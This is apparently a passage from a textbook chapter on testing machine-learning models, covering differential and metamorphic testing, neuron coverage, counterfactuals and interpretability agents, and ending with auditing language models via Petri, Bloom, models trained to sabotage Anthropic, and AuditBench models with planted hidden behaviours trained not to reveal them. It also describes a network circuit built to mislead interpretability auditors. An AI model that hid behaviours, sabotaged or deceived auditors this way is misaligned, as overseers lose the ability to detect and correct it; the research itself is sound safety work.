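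Neither approach corrects for a pool that differs from real use. If hard inputs make up 20% of what users send but only 10% of the pool, the model's error rate in use is 9%, while labelling the whole pool would give 5%. A tester who has kept the groups separate can correct the estimate if she learns the real mix and the error rate within each group is the same in use as in the pool. She weights the rates she has already measured by the real shares, $0.8\times1\%+0.2\times41\%$, and gets 9% without labelling more inputs.

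## Synthesising inputs that make a classifier fail

A pool of existing data contains only situations that someone recorded. If it has no photographs of roads at dusk, ranking it will not show how a driving model steers at dusk. A tester can make such photographs, usually by altering ordinary ones, but they come without labels. Software testers call whatever supplies the right answer an oracle, and a program that generates thousands of test inputs needs an oracle that takes less work than labelling by hand.

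Generated inputs may also stop making sense, like a blur midway between a 5 and a 7, but the classifier will still label them. As Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, an animal classifier given a photograph of a car still returns an animal.

### Searching for inputs on which models disagree

Another model's answer can substitute for a human label. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) took several models trained for the same task and altered an image the models agreed on until one of them gave a different answer. If the altered image has a single right answer, at least one model must be wrong about it. Programmers had long used this approach, called differential testing, on compilers and other conventional software. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes it as a pseudo-oracle because it can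 expose a mistake without supplying the right answer.

Suppose three models classify a photograph as a car, which is class $c$. DeepXplore picks one of them, model $j$, at random and changes the image to increase

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

$F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to "car". The first term keeps the other two models confident, and the second lowers model $j$'s confidence. If $\lambda_1=1$ and all three probabilities are 0.9, these two terms add up to 0.9. If changing $x$ leaves the other models at 0.9 and 0.8 but lowers model $j$ to 0.3, the sum rises to 1.4. The third term, $f_n(x)$, is the output of a neuron (a single computing unit in a network) that no earlier test has activated.

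At each step, DeepXplore computes the gradient of this expression with respect to the pixels, adjusts it to satisfy a constraint, and moves the image slightly in the resulting direction. One constraint changes every pixel by the same amount, so the image can only get lighter or darker. For Android malware, the search can add entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, but cannot delete entries or change the code. This is meant to keep the app working, so a malicious app should still be malicious.

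The method needs white-box access to every model. Pei and colleagues tried it on 15 models, three for each of five datasets. Starting from 2,000 seed inputs, they found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each model, averaging about one a second on a laptop. In one case, a driving model correctly steered left on a road photograph but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

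A disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. Pei and colleagues labelled each input by majority vote, and digit classifiers retrained on 100 of these inputs gained 1 to 3 points more accuracy than those retrained on random or adversarial ones. But the majority can be wrong, and the search can't find a mistake that all the models make. Pei and colleagues considered shared mistakes unlikely because developers usually build models independently. That reason seems weaker when the models learned from the same data, as the three digit classifiers did. The search can also fail when models are too similar. When two digit classifiers differed by only one training image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

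### Neuron coverage as a measure of test quality

DeepXplore's third term is there to raise neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues defined this as the share of a network's neurons $N$ whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one input in the test set $T$:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

If the tests activate five of a network's eight neurons, its coverage is 62.5%.

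Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates, is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test set runs. Tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run. Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. Ten random inputs gave 100% code coverage on all of Pei and colleagues' models, but never more than 34% neuron coverage. They found that two digits of the same class activated 74 neurons in common on average, compared with 46 for digits of different classes. They concluded that neuron coverage estimates how many of a network's learned rules the tests exercise.

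Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured it for ordinary images on eight models and found an average of 86% at a threshold of 0 but 1.2% at 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can bring coverage close to 100%.

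Harel-Canada and colleagues then examined whether tests get better as coverage rises. They took two standard attacks that use gradients to find small changes that fool a model, and added a penalty for uneven activations within a layer. This penalty tends to raise coverage. They varied the penalty and the attack settings to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. For every combination of model, attack and threshold, they correlated coverage with the share of images that fooled the model. They also measured how natural the images seemed, using two automatic scores, and how evenly the model's answers were spread across the classes.

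| Property compared with coverage | Strongly positive correlations (0.7 or more) | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fooled the model | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The strict cut-off of 0.7 makes coverage look somewhat worse in the first row than it was. For one image classifier, five of the eight correlations were between 0.5 and 0.6. The penalty also interferes with the attack. The average share of images that fooled the model fell from 65% without the penalty to 35% at its heaviest weight, and an unrelated penalty might have had a similar effect. The results are still good evidence against using coverage as a target when generating tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues warned against this use but did not claim that the measure was useless.

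*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the failures credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that accompanied it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Yan and colleagues retrained models on coverage-guided tests and found that the models' quality did not rise with coverage.

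One possible defence of coverage is that it measures breadth rather than the number of failures. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, noting that a test set made up entirely of edge cases may reveal many faults while covering little. If coverage is meant to measure breadth, the first row of the table doesn't count against it. But they also show that NLC, a successor that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, has trouble measuring breadth.

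NLC avoids thresholds by using the variances and covariances of neuron outputs. For a single neuron, it is the variance. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 score 100, and adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the score to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests. To fix this, Yuan and colleagues ignored inputs that lower the score, but the score then varies with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues think it could help guide a generator, and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still defends coverage by analogy with code, but neither gives testers much reason to treat high coverage as evidence that a model is reliable.

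### Making changes that should not matter

Metamorphic testing requires only one model. The tester chooses a change that should not affect the correct answer, such as slightly darkening a photograph, and compares the model's answers before and after. If $T$ is the change and $f$ is the classifier, she expects $f(T(x))=f(x)$. For a model that outputs a steering angle, she allows a small difference.

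Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two tools that generate test images for driving models. DeepTest applies geometric changes to road images and uses neuron coverage to guide the search. DeepRoad uses a generative network to make road scenes look rainy or snowy.

The basic method works with black-box access, even if the model returns only labels, and it doesn't require a label for the original image. If the answer changes when it shouldn't, at least one of the two answers is wrong, though the tester may not know which. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence, since a classifier that gives every image the same label would pass every such test. To save queries, a tester can use uncertainty scores to choose which altered inputs to run, as Arrieta did in work cited in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025).

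These methods assume that changing the input doesn't change its correct label. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when turned upside down, but a 6 becomes a 9. Even a suitable change can go too far, as when a photograph is darkened until nothing in it is visible.

### Searching in a generative model's latent space

Small changes to pixels only give a tester images close to those she already has. She can get more varied ones from a generative model. A variational autoencoder, for example, has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder that turns it back into an image. A random latent vector usually decodes to something that resembles the training data, whereas random pixels almost always look like noise. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) also turn latent vectors into images. They are trained to produce images that a second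 network, which separates real images from generated ones, misclassifies as real.

Sinvad, one of the tools that Riccio and Tonella studied, starts with the latent vector of an image whose label is known. It adds a random number to one entry, decodes the result into an image and queries the classifier to find changes that make a wrong answer more likely. Another tool, Feature Perturbations, alters the output of the generative model's early layers, which represent high-level features of the image. Both tools need a generative model trained on suitable data, but the only information they need from the classifier can be its output probabilities.

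These tools give the new image the original's label, on the assumption that a small move in latent space won't change what the image shows. But a small move from a 5 can produce either an unusual 5 or a clear 6. If it produces a 6 and the classifier answers "6", the tool reports a failure even though the answer is right. Someone therefore needs to look at the image before the tester can count it as a failure.

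Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, can generate test images too. A tester can vary the starting noise or the text description that steers the process. The intended label can still be wrong, because a model asked for a pizza may produce an image that people don't recognise as one.

### How many generated inputs people can still label

Riccio and Tonella measured how often test generators produce invalid inputs. An image can be valid without looking realistic. They ran DeepXplore (adapted to test a single model), DLFuzz, DeepJanus, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations. DLFuzz adds faint noise to the pixels, and DeepJanus redraws a digit as a set of curves and moves their control points.

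Every generated image had changed the classifier's answer. Each tool produced 100 images from handwritten 5s and 100 from house numbers showing a 5. All the tools except DeepJanus, which could not handle photographs, also produced 20 from photographs of pizza. The 220 assessors worked in pairs, choosing a class for each image or marking it as showing none. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which a pair disagreed about validity. Each cell in the table gives the share of the remaining images that were valid, then the share of those valid images that still had their original label.

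| Tool | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |

Most of the images were valid, but many had changed class. Of Sinvad's 100 supposed failures on house numbers, the assessors agreed that 67 were valid, and only about six of those still showed a 5. The classifier may well have been right about the other valid images. DLFuzz did best on handwritten digits because its changes were so faint, but this also kept its images close to the originals. Riccio and Tonella consider such pixel changes more relevant to security than to ordinary use, where that kind of noise rarely occurs.

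The percentages for photographs are rough. The assessors agreed on only ten of Sinvad's 20 images, so its 60% means six pictures. The study also used only one starting class per dataset, and 5s may turn into other digits more or less easily than 1s do. Its generative tools used variational autoencoders and GANs, so the results don't show how often images from diffusion models stay valid.

Because human checks are slow, Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, trained on the classifier's training data, that reproduces familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. They reject an image if its reproduction error is above a cut-off. SelfOracle sets the cut-off from the errors on training images, while DAIV chooses the one that best separates ordinary images from unrelated ones, such as pictures of clothing when the task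 is reading digits.

The validators agreed with the assessors 78% of the time, but this overstates their usefulness. Both accepted all 19 of the handwritten-digit images that the assessors had found invalid. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 valid images from DeepXplore, mainly because the backgrounds were no longer pure black. Both validators accepted every photograph, so their 87% accuracy there was just the average share that the assessors had accepted. Neither checks whether an image has kept its label, and both accepted all of Sinvad's house-number images. A tester can use validators like these to flag unusual images, but still needs people to confirm the failures.

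### A metamorphic test with a human check

Suppose a tester has 1,000 scanned digits and assumes that thinning the pen strokes by one pixel won't change which digit each scan shows. She sends both versions of each scan to a classifier, and its answer changes for 120 of them. If she didn't check whether the thinned images still show the same digits, she would report a failure rate of 12%.

She then asks people to read the 120 thinned digits. The strokes in 30 of them have broken up so badly that nobody can read them. Another 18 now look like a different digit, such as an 8 that has lost its left side and become a 3. The remaining 72 still show the original digit, so their label flips pass the check.

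Dividing 72 by 1,000 gives 7.2%, which is too low because the 1,000 still include spoiled images on which the answer didn't change. To estimate how many, she has people read a random 200 of the 880 images on which the answer didn't change. They find that 20 are unreadable or show a different digit, which suggests about 88 among all 880. That leaves about 792 usable images without a flip and 72 with one.

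| Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| All flips, all images: 120/1,000 | 12.0% |
| Surviving flips, all images: 72/1,000 | 7.2% |
| Surviving flips, usable images: 72/864 | 8.3% |

The check matters even more when she compares different changes. Thinning the strokes by two pixels might produce 300 flips, two and a half times as many as the weaker change. But if people can still read the original digit in only 60 of those images, the stronger change has produced fewer real failures.

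## Finding samples that show how a model decides

A failed metamorphic test can show how a model decides as well as where it errs. If a classifier labels a thick 6 correctly but labels the same digit a 1 when its strokes are thinner, its answer depends on stroke width. Testers can use such pairs without knowing the right answer, because they are testing what the model's answer depends on.

### The smallest change that flips the answer

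A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have produced a different answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted her with £45,000. To find such a change, they keep the model $f$ fixed and search for an input $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ and gets the target answer $y'$:

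$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term penalises inputs whose output misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the original. In practice the search starts with a small $\lambda$ and raises it until the output is close enough to $y'$. Wachter and colleagues use gradients, but a tester with black-box access could vary one feature at a time and bisect, as in the threshold example. Each counterfactual also reveals a point near the decision boundary, which helps anyone trying to copy the model.

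The distance $d$ decides which change counts as smallest. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature $k$ typically varies across the data. If it is £10,000 for income and two years for time in a job, raising the applicant's income by £15,000 costs 1.5, while six more years in her job cost 3. The search would return the higher income if either change would get her the loan. Adding up absolute differences also tends to put the whole change on a few features, which makes the result easier to read. (The formula needs a manual fix for any feature that has the same value in more than half the records, because its MAD is zero.)

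The choice of distance can greatly change the result. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student, with an average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the prediction was slightly above average. The researchers asked what would lower it to the average. With plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. With the MAD distance, it was an exam score of 34 and no other change. For another student, the squared distance produced an impossible grade average of −1.6.

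For both black students in the sample, the closest counterfactual changed their race to white and raised their exam score. Changing race unnecessarily would have increased the distance, so race must have affected those predictions. The same network's counterfactuals for white students did not change race, so a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged isn't evidence that the model ignores it.

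### Changing only the postcode

A tester who suspects that a particular feature affects a model's decisions can change only that feature to create a minimal pair, which is two inputs that differ in one respect. For example, she could take 200 random applications from district A, replace each postcode with one from district B, and send both versions to a lender's model.

| | Approved with postcode B | Refused with postcode B |
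|---|---|---|
| Approved with postcode A | 116 | 24 |
| Refused with postcode A | 2 | 58 |

The decision flipped in 26 pairs, or 13%. If the model always gives the same answer to the same application, the postcode caused these flips, because nothing else differed. The flip went against the applicant in 24 of the 26 pairs. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 95,000 tests. Across all applications from district A, the flip rate for this change is probably between 8% and 18%.

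The model may also have used the postcode in the other 174 pairs, without changing the decision. For example, a model might approve scores above 0.5 and subtract 0.04 for postcode B. It would use the postcode for everyone, but only applicants scoring between 0.50 and 0.54 before the subtraction would lose their loan. If the tester could see scores, she would see the drop in every pair. If she could see only labels, her count would depend on how many applicants were near the cut-off, and a sample chosen for uncertainty would give a much higher figure. Even if none of 200 random pairs flipped, the true rate could still be up to about 1.5%, and other postcodes could have a larger effect.

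The correlation between postcodes and other features, such as house prices, previous addresses and the nearest branch, is a harder problem. If the lender removes the postcode from the model's inputs, changing it will flip no decisions, however well the remaining features identify the district. Suppose the lender refuses 55% of real applicants from B and 30% from A. Changing only the postcode raised refusals in the sample from 60 to 82, or from 30% to 41%, which accounts for 11 points of the 25-point gap. The other 14 come from other differences between the two groups of applicants. The test doesn't show whether those differences reflect ability to repay or stand in for the address. Moving applicants from B to A might also give a different split, since the effect of a postcode can depend on the rest of the application.

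Some edited applications may describe people who don't exist, such as the owner of a £900,000 house in a district where no house costs more than £300,000. The model's training data probably included nothing like them, so its answers may not reflect how it treats real people. Wachter and colleagues' search has the same weakness because it treats features as independent. They accept this because it is difficult to accurately model how features causally affect one another. They also consider large-scale statistical analysis better for finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions. They note that showing a protected attribute affected a decision doesn't by itself prove unlawful discrimination.

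### Controlled changes to text

Text rarely has columns to edit, so a tester has to decide which small changes should affect the model's answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that organises these decisions as a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation or names, and the columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers, often made by filling in a template. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, like the metamorphic tests on images. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

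Ribeiro and colleagues ran the tests on commercial services that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. These are some of the failure rates, from late 2019:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentence with an emotive adjective | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
| Changing a place name should not change the answer | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Adding an insult should not make the text more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
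| Negative statement that the end of the sentence negates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |

A typical sentence for the last test was "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." All three services handled most of the short emotive sentences but failed on nearly all sentences like this one, which suggests that they responded to words like "awful" and made little use of a later negation. A single overall accuracy figure would have hidden this pattern. In a user study, people with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

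Contrast sets test for shortcuts by changing the correct answer while leaving most of the input the same. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a model judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs. A sentence about two dogs facing each other is true of one pair, and replacing "dogs" with "cats" makes it false. An adversarial example instead changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same.

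The method addresses gaps that a random test set shares with the training data. In one well-known dataset, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the words "sleeping", "TV" and "cat" hardly ever appear in pairs where it does. A model could learn to answer "no" whenever "cat" appears and still score well. If an expert edited a "cat" example so that the second sentence did follow, a model using this shortcut would get it wrong. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built the dataset write these edits without looking at any model's answers, so that the set doesn't reflect one model's quirks. About a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 examples for many of the datasets they tried.

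Model performance was up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right. A model that is right 90% of the time and makes errors at random would get every example right in only 66% of four-example sets, so a tester should compare consistency with that figure rather than with 90%. Gardner and colleagues add that contrast sets can show that a model's boundary is wrong near an example but can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can label every nearby input.

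### Inputs that most activate a unit

A tester with white-box access can also study what makes an internal part of the network respond. In an image classifier, this part is usually a unit, which is a single neuron or one of the filters that the network applies across the whole picture. The simplest method is to run many photographs through the network and look at the few that activate the unit most. If they all show dog faces, the unit may detect dog faces.

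Activation maximisation synthesises an image instead. If $a_u(x)$ is the activation of unit $u$ on image $x$, the method looks for

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\,\bigl[a_u(x)-\rho(x)\bigr].$$

Activation maximisation synthesises an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. It starts with random noise and, like DeepXplore, follows the gradient in small steps. A penalty $\rho$ discourages the noisy patterns that the search would otherwise produce. The method is useful because a photograph of a dog on grass doesn't show whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass, while a synthesised image should contain only what raises the activation.

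*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether synthesised images or real photographs better help people predict what activates a filter in Inception V1, an image classifier often studied with synthesised images. Participants saw reference images for one filter and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, the ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthesised references, against 50% for guessing. With real photographs they were right 92% of the time and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Real photographs also helped more in a second experiment with 23 people, and experts did no better than beginners. When participants saw only one reference image, their accuracy was 65% with a synthesised image and 73% with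 a real one.

These figures are close to a best case, as Borowski and colleagues intended. One of the two new photographs was among those that activated the filter most, and the other was among those that activated it least. Telling a strong activation from a moderate one would be harder, and the experiment didn't test it.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that synthesised images can be completely misleading. They added a small circuit to Inception V1, including a classifier that was 99.5% accurate at distinguishing photographs from the synthetic images that appear during the search. The circuit passed on a unit's normal response to photographs but substituted another unit's response to synthetic images, so a unit that responded to feathers could produce a picture of a donut. Applying this to the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy on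 photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could in principle use such a circuit to mislead an auditor.

Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in Inception V1, a network nobody had altered to deceive the tester. They synthesised an image for each class and compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those from photographs. The synthetic image activated the same final unit as photographs of its class, but through largely different processing. In about the first two thirds of the network, the activations from cat photographs, for example, were about as similar to those from the synthetic cat image as to those from photographs of other things, such as flowers or pizzas.

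You can infer little about a function from its maximum, and better-looking images would not change that. Take two units whose input is a number from 0 to 1. The first unit's activation equals its input. The second's stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.99, then rises to 1. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, but at an input of 0.9 the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0. Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this for neural networks. Someone who knows only the minimum and maximum values and the inputs that produce them can't guarantee a better guess about the value at another input than the midpoint of the two. They recommend using synthesised images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

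Real photographs give the tester more examples to look at, but the few that activate a unit most strongly also come from one end of its activation range. Every unit has nine top-ranked photographs, even if it has no clear function. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) objects that earlier methods for explaining neurons use only strongly activating samples.

### Testing an explanation on new inputs

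An explanation has to predict the model's answers on samples that weren't used to form it. Almost any nine photographs have something in common, so an explanation gains very little support from fitting the nine that suggested it. The new samples should include some on which the explanation predicts no response.

Language-model agents can now run much of this process. MAIA, a 2024 system by Rott Shaham and colleagues, proposes what a part of a vision model responds to, tests the idea on generated or edited images, and revises it. Its successor, SAIA, adds a separate check at the end. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which SAIA concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. For the check, a second language model wrote descriptions of teddy bears with and without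 such settings, and an image generator turned them into pictures. The tested model gave its highest scores to pictures of children playing with the bear, so SAIA dropped its first explanation and began another round.

Li and colleagues built 130 test models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector whose score dropped when there was no beach. SAIA's explanations predicted the scores of new images better than those of a MAIA-style agent. In five extra models that required two attributes together, SAIA found both attributes in 80% of cases, while the MAIA-style agent never did. In another five that needed only one of two attributes, SAIA found both in 20% of cases, probably because it stopped after finding the first. These percentages are rough because there were so few models. SAIA also depends on its image generator, which may draw rare combinations badly.

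For language models, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of these features. Its agent, DAFI, writes prompts that should activate a feature and near misses that should not. The score is $2AB/(A+B)$, where $A$ is the share of the former that activate the feature and $B$ is the share of near misses that don't.

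The near misses can expose an explanation that is too narrow. Suppose the explanation is "dogs" but the feature responds to any pet. Prompts about dogs and about tax law would give a perfect score. Replacing half of the tax prompts with prompts about cats and hamsters would lower $B$ to 50% and the score to 67%. On 100 features of Gemma 2, a small Google model, DAFI scored 91.4%, against 78.3% for an earlier agent called SAGE.

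Knowing what activates a feature isn't enough to know what the model does with it, so DAFI also strengthens the feature artificially and records which words become more likely. A feature that responds to cats might promote words like "cute". Among features with reliable explanations for both what activates them and what they promote, the two differed in 70.7% of cases.

The more often an agent revises and retests an explanation, the more likely a wrong one is to pass by chance. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses 24 test cases and a target accuracy of 80% by default, so an explanation needs 20 correct predictions to pass. An explanation with a true accuracy of 70% would pass about 11% of the time. If an agent tried ten such explanations on separate sets of cases, at least one would pass about 69% of the time. A tester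 can guard against this by testing the final explanation on a new set of cases after the agent has stopped, and reporting only that result.

Agents do less well when they have to explain how several components work together. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested their agent, HYVE, on 84 small networks whose 163 components had known roles. HYVE chose the correct role from five labels for 67% to 79% of components, depending on the language model it used. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 44%. HYVE described the network's overall task correctly in 25% to 83% of cases. On a ten-component circuit for addition in Llama-3-8B, a Meta language model, it described eight components correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, six with GPT-5.4 and one with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stronger models usually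 formed reasonable hypotheses, and most failures came later, from incomplete tests or code that didn't run.

An agent can describe a network's task correctly without testing the network. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified the overall task as often as HYVE did, but it altered the network's activations to test its explanation in only 15 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

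An agent may also recall a published explanation instead of working it out from experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with published ones. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, did about as well as the same model making a single pass over precomputed results. But the model could list the components of at least one circuit from memory. Performance fell when Haklay and colleagues replaced most of the experimental results with shuffled ones, so the model was not relying on memory alone.

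The published explanations were sometimes wrong too. Researchers had described one component of a small language model as a "previous-token" head, meaning it mainly draws information from the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked this on 150 new texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

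## Generating test scenarios for language models

Language-model agents can also test how another model behaves in conversation. Existing data is a poor source of such tests because a language model accepts any text and a conversation can go in any direction. Some behaviour also takes several turns to appear, so a tester could send thousands of single prompts and never see it. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B sometimes expresses apparent emotional distress, but only after several exchanges with a user (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*).

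Language models answer in free text, so a person or another model has to read each answer and decide whether it shows the behaviour. Fixed sets of test questions also go out of date. Anthropic notes that they can end up in the training data of later models, and that models can improve so much that a test no longer measures what its designers intended. Testers therefore often use one language model to write the scenarios and another to score the results.

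### From model-written prompts to auditor agents

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues used a language model to generate adversarial inputs for another. In 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, used reinforcement learning to train investigator agents to search for prompts that bring out a specified behaviour. The training makes the agents more likely to repeat what worked, so their searches improve, but it takes a lot of computing power.

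An auditor agent is a language model that writes and runs whole test conversations with another model. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool built around one. In its first trial, Petri tested 14 leading models using 111 short instructions from Anthropic and brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a joint project with the UK AI Security Institute and includes more than 170 instructions.

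Testers use Petri to explore a model's behaviour, and Bloom to measure one behaviour that they name in advance. Bloom generates many scenarios for that behaviour and estimates how often and how severely it appears. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four behaviours on 16 models. These frequencies apply to the scenarios Bloom generated, so a model that shows a behaviour in 30% of them may show it in a far smaller share of ordinary conversations, for the same reason that a sample of hard inputs overstates a classifier's error rate.

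### One audit from start to finish

A researcher might want to know whether a coding assistant is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users when it shouldn't. She writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to test, such as whether the assistant will support a bad code change when the user insists on it. The auditor agent plans a scenario around this instruction and might invent a small company, a piece of software and an engineer who is attached to his own fix.

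The auditor then starts a conversation with the target, the model under test. It plays the engineer and makes up the results of any software tools the target tries to use. If the target objects to the change, the auditor can argue back, or return to an earlier point and continue differently. A third model, the judge, then reads the finished transcript and scores it on several dimensions, by default from 1 to 10. The researcher sorts the transcripts by score and reads the most interesting ones.

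The researcher also needs to read some of the low-scoring transcripts. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes a sycophancy audit in which the auditor wrote its tool commands as plain text, so they never ran. The judge had no conversation to read, and the run got the lowest possible score, as it would have with a well-behaved target.

Judge errors matter most for rare behaviours. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 20 of 1,000 transcripts, and the judge catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 18 real cases and 49 false ones, which makes the behaviour look more than three times as common as it is. If $q$ is the share of transcripts flagged, $s$ the share of real cases caught and $f$ the false-positive rate, the corrected frequency is

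$$\frac{q-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.067-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.02.$$

The correction works only if the tester knows $f$ precisely. If she believed it was 6% when it was really 5%, she would get a frequency of 0.8%, less than half the true frequency. Measuring $f$ that precisely takes many hand-labelled transcripts. Gupta and colleagues report that Bloom's scores correlate strongly with their own labels, but according to Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, a summary of Bloom's published results, that check used only 40 transcripts. Even if all 40 had been innocent, a judge with a false-positive rate of either 5% or 6% would have flagged about two of them, so the sample was too small to distinguish the two rates.

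Averaging scores from several judges can reduce random errors. Slater and colleagues averaged the scores of three models after finding that their original judge, Claude Sonnet 5, often refused to score the transcripts. The three models agreed moderately on the behaviour scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But three models can make the same mistake, and the study had no human judges to compare them with.

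### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

To find out whether an audit works, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditor agent identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models. That is encouraging, but two benign models are a small sample, and an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

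*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder task and a larger sample, with 14 behaviours planted in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some, like flattery, show up in many conversations, while others depend on the situation. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to users who are Anthropic researchers.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. Transcript distillation trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which testers had observed the behaviour. The resulting models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers collected prompts that led them to do so and trained the models to answer those prompts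 without revealing anything. One training method used only examples of good answers, and the other, KTO, also used the revealing answers as examples of what to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of training against disclosure gave 56 models.

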